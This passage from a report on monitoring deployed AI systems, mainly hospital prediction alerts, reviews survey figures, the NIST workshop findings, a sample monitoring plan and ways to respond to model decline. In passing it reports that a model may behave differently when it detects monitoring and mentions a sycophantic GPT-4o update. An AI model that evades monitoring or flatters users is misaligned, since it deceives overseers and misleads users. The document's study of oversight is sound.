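Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, but found that 53% of hospitals monitored most or all models. Their sample of 1,752 hospitals included some whose models run outside the patient record system. They also found that 40% of the hospitals that monitored most of their predictive models already used generative AI, as did 39% of the rest. Hospitals therefore do not seem to wait until they can monitor simpler models before adopting more complicated ones.

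Survey figures can change meaning when other writers repeat them. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, reports that only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models in 2024. That figure appears to be the share of hospitals that monitored all or most of their models, a qualifier the review omits.

In its latest questionnaire, the American Hospital Association (2026) specifies monitoring of "accuracy, bias or impact" and adds a separate question about generative AI. It still does not ask how often hospitals monitor.

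### Where the 48% figure for companies comes from

Articles about AI drift often state that only 48% of organisations monitor their AI systems. The figure comes from Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, sponsored by Pacific AI, which sells AI governance products. Between February and May 2025, 351 people answered the survey online. Gradient Flow recruited them through its own newsletter, Pacific AI's newsletter, industry partners and advertising. It then excluded respondents whose organisations had no active interest in generative AI, so the 48% is a share of the remaining 316.

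In the survey, 48% of respondents listed monitoring AI systems in production among the governance practices their organisations had adopted. Only 30% of organisations had generative AI in production, so many of those who reported monitoring must have meant other kinds of AI, or trials or plans. Some of those who did not report monitoring may have had nothing to monitor. The 48% is therefore not the share of deployed systems that are monitored, or the share of organisations with deployed systems that monitor them.

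The results are also inconsistent. Gradient Flow's summary gives the share of small companies that monitor as 9%, while its conclusion gives 29%.

TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* repeats the 48% figure without describing the sample. Dataversity mistakenly reports that 48% of organisations do not monitor, when the survey implies 52%. Help Net Security's *Bridging the AI model governance gap* describes a different survey, in which 70% of respondents had some mechanism for detecting drift or unexpected behaviour. A company may have such a mechanism but seldom look at its results, so the 70% and the 48% may not conflict.

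Such surveys can be biased in either direction. A company that sells governance products benefits from a low figure for monitoring, but readers of a newsletter about AI governance probably work at companies that monitor more than others do. The more useful finding may be that respondents most often blamed weak governance on pressure to release products quickly, which 45% of all respondents and 56% of technical leaders mentioned.

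### What teams monitor and what they neglect

The review by Naveed and colleagues shows what people measure when they monitor deployed systems, or at least what they write about. It covers academic papers and practitioners' writing, such as company blogs and the documentation of monitoring tools. The researchers searched six databases, including the first 200 results from Google, and found 9,147 items. Removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts left 322, and following citations added another 109. After reading these, they kept 136, of which 100 came from journals, conferences and workshops. The other 36 included preprints, websites and blogs.

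Model performance, data drift and anomalies received the most attention. Among reasons to monitor, practitioners cited declining performance about twice as often as academics did, and safety violations about half as often. Naveed and colleagues attribute the academic interest in safety to the many papers about physical systems such as vehicles and robots.

Privacy, trust and sustainability appeared only in the academic papers, and just one paper covered business value. The omission of calibration is more worrying for a hospital. Twenty-eight sources used accuracy as a performance measure and seven used the area under a curve, such as AUROC, but the review's tables of metrics do not include a calibration slope or intercept. Two papers used log loss, which gets worse when calibration does but can also get worse for other reasons. A team that copied common practice could therefore have missed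 most of the ward alert's early decline.

Two of the most popular tools, Grafana and Prometheus, track the computer system rather than the model, with measures such as memory use and response times. A team that tracks only these measures could accurately report that it monitors its AI, even though it does not measure whether the answers are right.

There is also little evidence that the proposed methods work in practice. Only 13% of the sources reported an evaluation in industry. About half relied on laboratory experiments or similar academic tests, and nearly a quarter offered no evaluation beyond a small example. The review excludes language models. It also excludes studies of how to adapt a system after a problem, so it provides little guidance on what a team should do after an alarm.

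### What practitioners find difficult

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) wrote *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The report focuses on generative AI. In April and May 2025, the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops, one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 participants from the institute's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, but the report gives a total of more than 250, including about 200 experts from outside government.

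The researchers also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements into six categories of monitoring, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way.

| Category | Question | A difficulty from the workshops or papers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Labels arrive late, cost too much or never arrive |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs sit on many separate machines |
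| Human factors | Are the outputs clear to people and of high quality? | Pop-up surveys mostly attract unhappy users |
| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | Rules vary between places and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system help people flourish? | Incident reports miss small harms to thousands of people |

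Declining performance falls mainly under functionality. Rao and colleagues concluded that practitioners were less concerned about what to measure here than how to measure it. One participant asked how to detect when a model "becomes stale".

Part of the problem is the lack of a baseline. Participants asked whether teams had measured performance at the start, and wanted agreed thresholds that would trigger a review when performance moved too far from that baseline. Detecting slow declines also requires long records, which are expensive to keep. With generative AI, the same request can produce different answers, so one changed answer is not evidence that the system has become worse.

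Organisations that buy AI have less information about it than its developers. Participants said they could not see how suppliers' applications used their data, and that releases came so quickly that they struggled to check new features before staff received them. Another participant asked how a team should monitor drift when it intervenes soon after each warning. Hospitals have the same problem when staff respond to an alert and prevent the event it predicted.

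Participants were also unsure what to do when a monitor finds an anomaly, and who has the authority to act. Hospitals may have this problem even when they assign responsibility. In Chang and colleagues' results, 74% of hospitals named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. More reviewers may catch more faults, but each may assume that somebody else will switch the system off.

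The report collects opinions and does not test any monitoring method. Its organisers took notes instead of recording the workshops. The number of statements in each category reflects what participants discussed, not how many organisations have a particular problem or how much harm it causes.

### A monitoring plan for one clinical alert

A written plan can settle in advance what to do and who decides. TechTarget recommends naming a "drift owner" to raise the alarm and gives the example of pausing a rollout if users override 30% of outputs. This rule is easy to follow, but overrides can also rise because users have become suspicious of an unchanged system. A fuller plan would have these steps:

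1. Write down the safety requirement and every assumption it depends on.
2. For each assumption, choose a signal that would change if the assumption failed, and decide how often to check it.
3. Set a threshold, and make sure that enough cases will arrive to distinguish a real change from chance.
4. Decide what staff must do when the signal crosses the threshold, and by when.
5. Name one person who makes the decision, and a deputy.
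6. When labels arrive, check whether the response was right and correct the plan if it was not.

A hospital might fill in the plan for the ward alert like this. The numbers are illustrative, and a real hospital would derive them from its own hazards and records.

| Assumption | Signal and frequency | Threshold | Response and deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent vital signs reach the model | Share of scores without vital signs from the past six hours, checked hourly | Twice the usual share for three hours | Mark affected scores as unreliable within an hour and repair the feed within a day | Duty IT manager |
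| Fields in the patient record keep their meaning | Scores for 50 test patients, checked after every software update | Any unexplained change | Suspend the alert the same day until staff find the cause | Head of clinical informatics |
| Predicted risks match actual transfers | Calibration slope over the past three months, checked monthly | Below 0.90 by more than chance would explain | Find the cause within a week, then repair or recalibrate within 30 days | Chair of the AI committee |
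| The model ranks patients well | AUROC over the past three months, checked monthly | Below 0.80 by more than chance would explain | Warn ward staff within a day, then retrain or withdraw the model within 60 days | Chair of the AI committee |
| Staff respond to alerts | Share of alerts that staff review within 30 minutes, checked weekly | Below 80% | Ask staff for the reasons within a week and correct them within a month | Head nurse |
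| Failures of the alert do not cause serious harm | Incident reports, checked daily | One case | Investigate the same day and suspend the alert if the cause could recur | Medical director |

Given the decline Kopanitsa recorded, the third row could have led to an investigation in the first six months, while the fourth would probably have triggered nothing until later.

After calibration crosses its threshold, the hospital may wait three days for labels, a month for the next check, a week for a diagnosis and 30 days for a repair, or about 70 days in total. The ward alert produced roughly 1,700 to 2,300 scores a day, so staff would see another 120,000 to 160,000 scores before the repair. The plan therefore also needs a temporary measure, such as a warning beside each score or a different alert threshold, unless the hospital can show that the errors are harmless.

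### Choosing a response

The right response depends on what caused the decline, and each response can cause harm of its own.

| Response | What it can correct | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Risks that are too high, too low or too extreme | Patients who still need attention may stop triggering alerts |
| Retraining | Changed relations between inputs and outcomes | The new model may learn from faulty data, or change answers that users rely on |
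| Rollback | Faults from a recent update | Old faults return, and the older model may fit current patients less well |
| Restricted use | Failures limited to certain patients or conditions | Excluded patients lose the system's help, and staff may forget the limits |
| Withdrawal | All errors that come from using the system | Everyone loses its benefits, and staff may no longer do the checks it replaced |

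Recalibration does not change the order in which the model ranks patients, but it can change which patients trigger alerts. If the hospital recalibrated the ward alert and kept a 20% threshold, patients with old scores between 20% and about 37% would stop triggering alerts. This would be a mistake if the old scores were accurate and staff had been preventing transfers among these patients, so the hospital needs to check for this before recalibrating.

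Rollback is a quick fix when an update caused the problem, as with OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o. It could not have fixed the ward alert, which nobody had updated.

Restricting a system works best when software can enforce the limit. For example, a hospital could hide scores from the second Epic sepsis model during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count, instead of expecting doctors to remember that those scores are unreliable.

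Keeping a degraded system in use can be safer than withdrawing it. Suppose an alert once prevented 20 deteriorations per 1,000 patients but now prevents only 10. Switching it off would lead to 10 more deteriorations per 1,000 unless staff found those patients in another way. The hospital must weigh this against the harm from false alarms and misplaced reassurance. But a requirement offers little protection if managers can ignore it whenever a system still seems useful. The plan should state who may allow continued use after a violation, what evidence they need and when the permission ends.

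Stopping a system can also be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other physical AI systems, gives the example of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. It may be safer to move the robot into whichever state carries the least risk for that task. The survey adds that human intervention offers little protection if operators lack the information, time or authority to act. Similarly, a hospital nurse who suspects that an alert is wrong may have no power to suspend it.

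### Too many alarms

A monitoring plan that tracks many signals can produce more alarms than staff can investigate. The surveys offer almost no evidence on how often this happens or which remedies work. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 136 sources and found only one with the goal of preventing alert fatigue, although most of the commercial monitoring tools they list can send alerts.

A hospital that monitors ten signals for each of 20 models, and tests every signal daily with a 1% false-alarm rate, would receive 200 × 365 × 0.01 = 730 false alarms a year. If each model declined once a year and each decline caused one alarm, fewer than 3% of the alarms would be real. Weekly tests with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms a year, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be real if the tests still caught every decline.

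Slower detection may be acceptable for calibration, which usually changes over months, but a broken data feed needs attention within hours. The hospital could send data feed alarms straight to IT staff and alert clinicians only to signals that bear on a safety requirement.

### Retraining by schedule or by trigger

Some teams retrain a model on fixed dates, and others do so when a signal crosses a threshold. Neither Rao et al. nor Naveed et al. compare the results of the two policies. Workshop participants asked whether time or events should determine when to re-evaluate a system. Only one source in Naveed et al.'s review proposed tracking how often a team retrains its models.

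Experiments by Vela and colleagues suggest that the choice between a schedule and a trigger depends on how a model ages. A schedule suits a model whose error grows steadily, because the team can estimate when the error will become too large. It works much less well for a model that stays accurate for a long time and then fails abruptly, since any fixed date is likely to be too early or too late. A trigger can respond to an abrupt failure but may miss a slow decline that stays just short of the threshold.

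Late labels reduce the advantage of frequent retraining. Suppose a sepsis alert's sensitivity suddenly falls from 90% to 85% and labels take eight weeks to arrive. A hospital that retrains only when it detects a fall would need about 80 days to detect this one, using the test described in the section on statistical theory. A hospital that retrains every month would have no labels from after the change for the first 56 days, so its first useful retraining would come after about 71 days on average. Only about 15 days of labelled cases would then reflect the new conditions, which may be too few to learn from. The monthly schedule would lead to retraining about nine days sooner, but the hospital would have to validate 12 new models a year.

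A hospital can combine the two policies by evaluating the model on fixed dates and retraining it only when the results justify a change. It should then compare the new model with the old one on data from recent patients that neither model was trained on, and keep the old version in case the new one performs worse.
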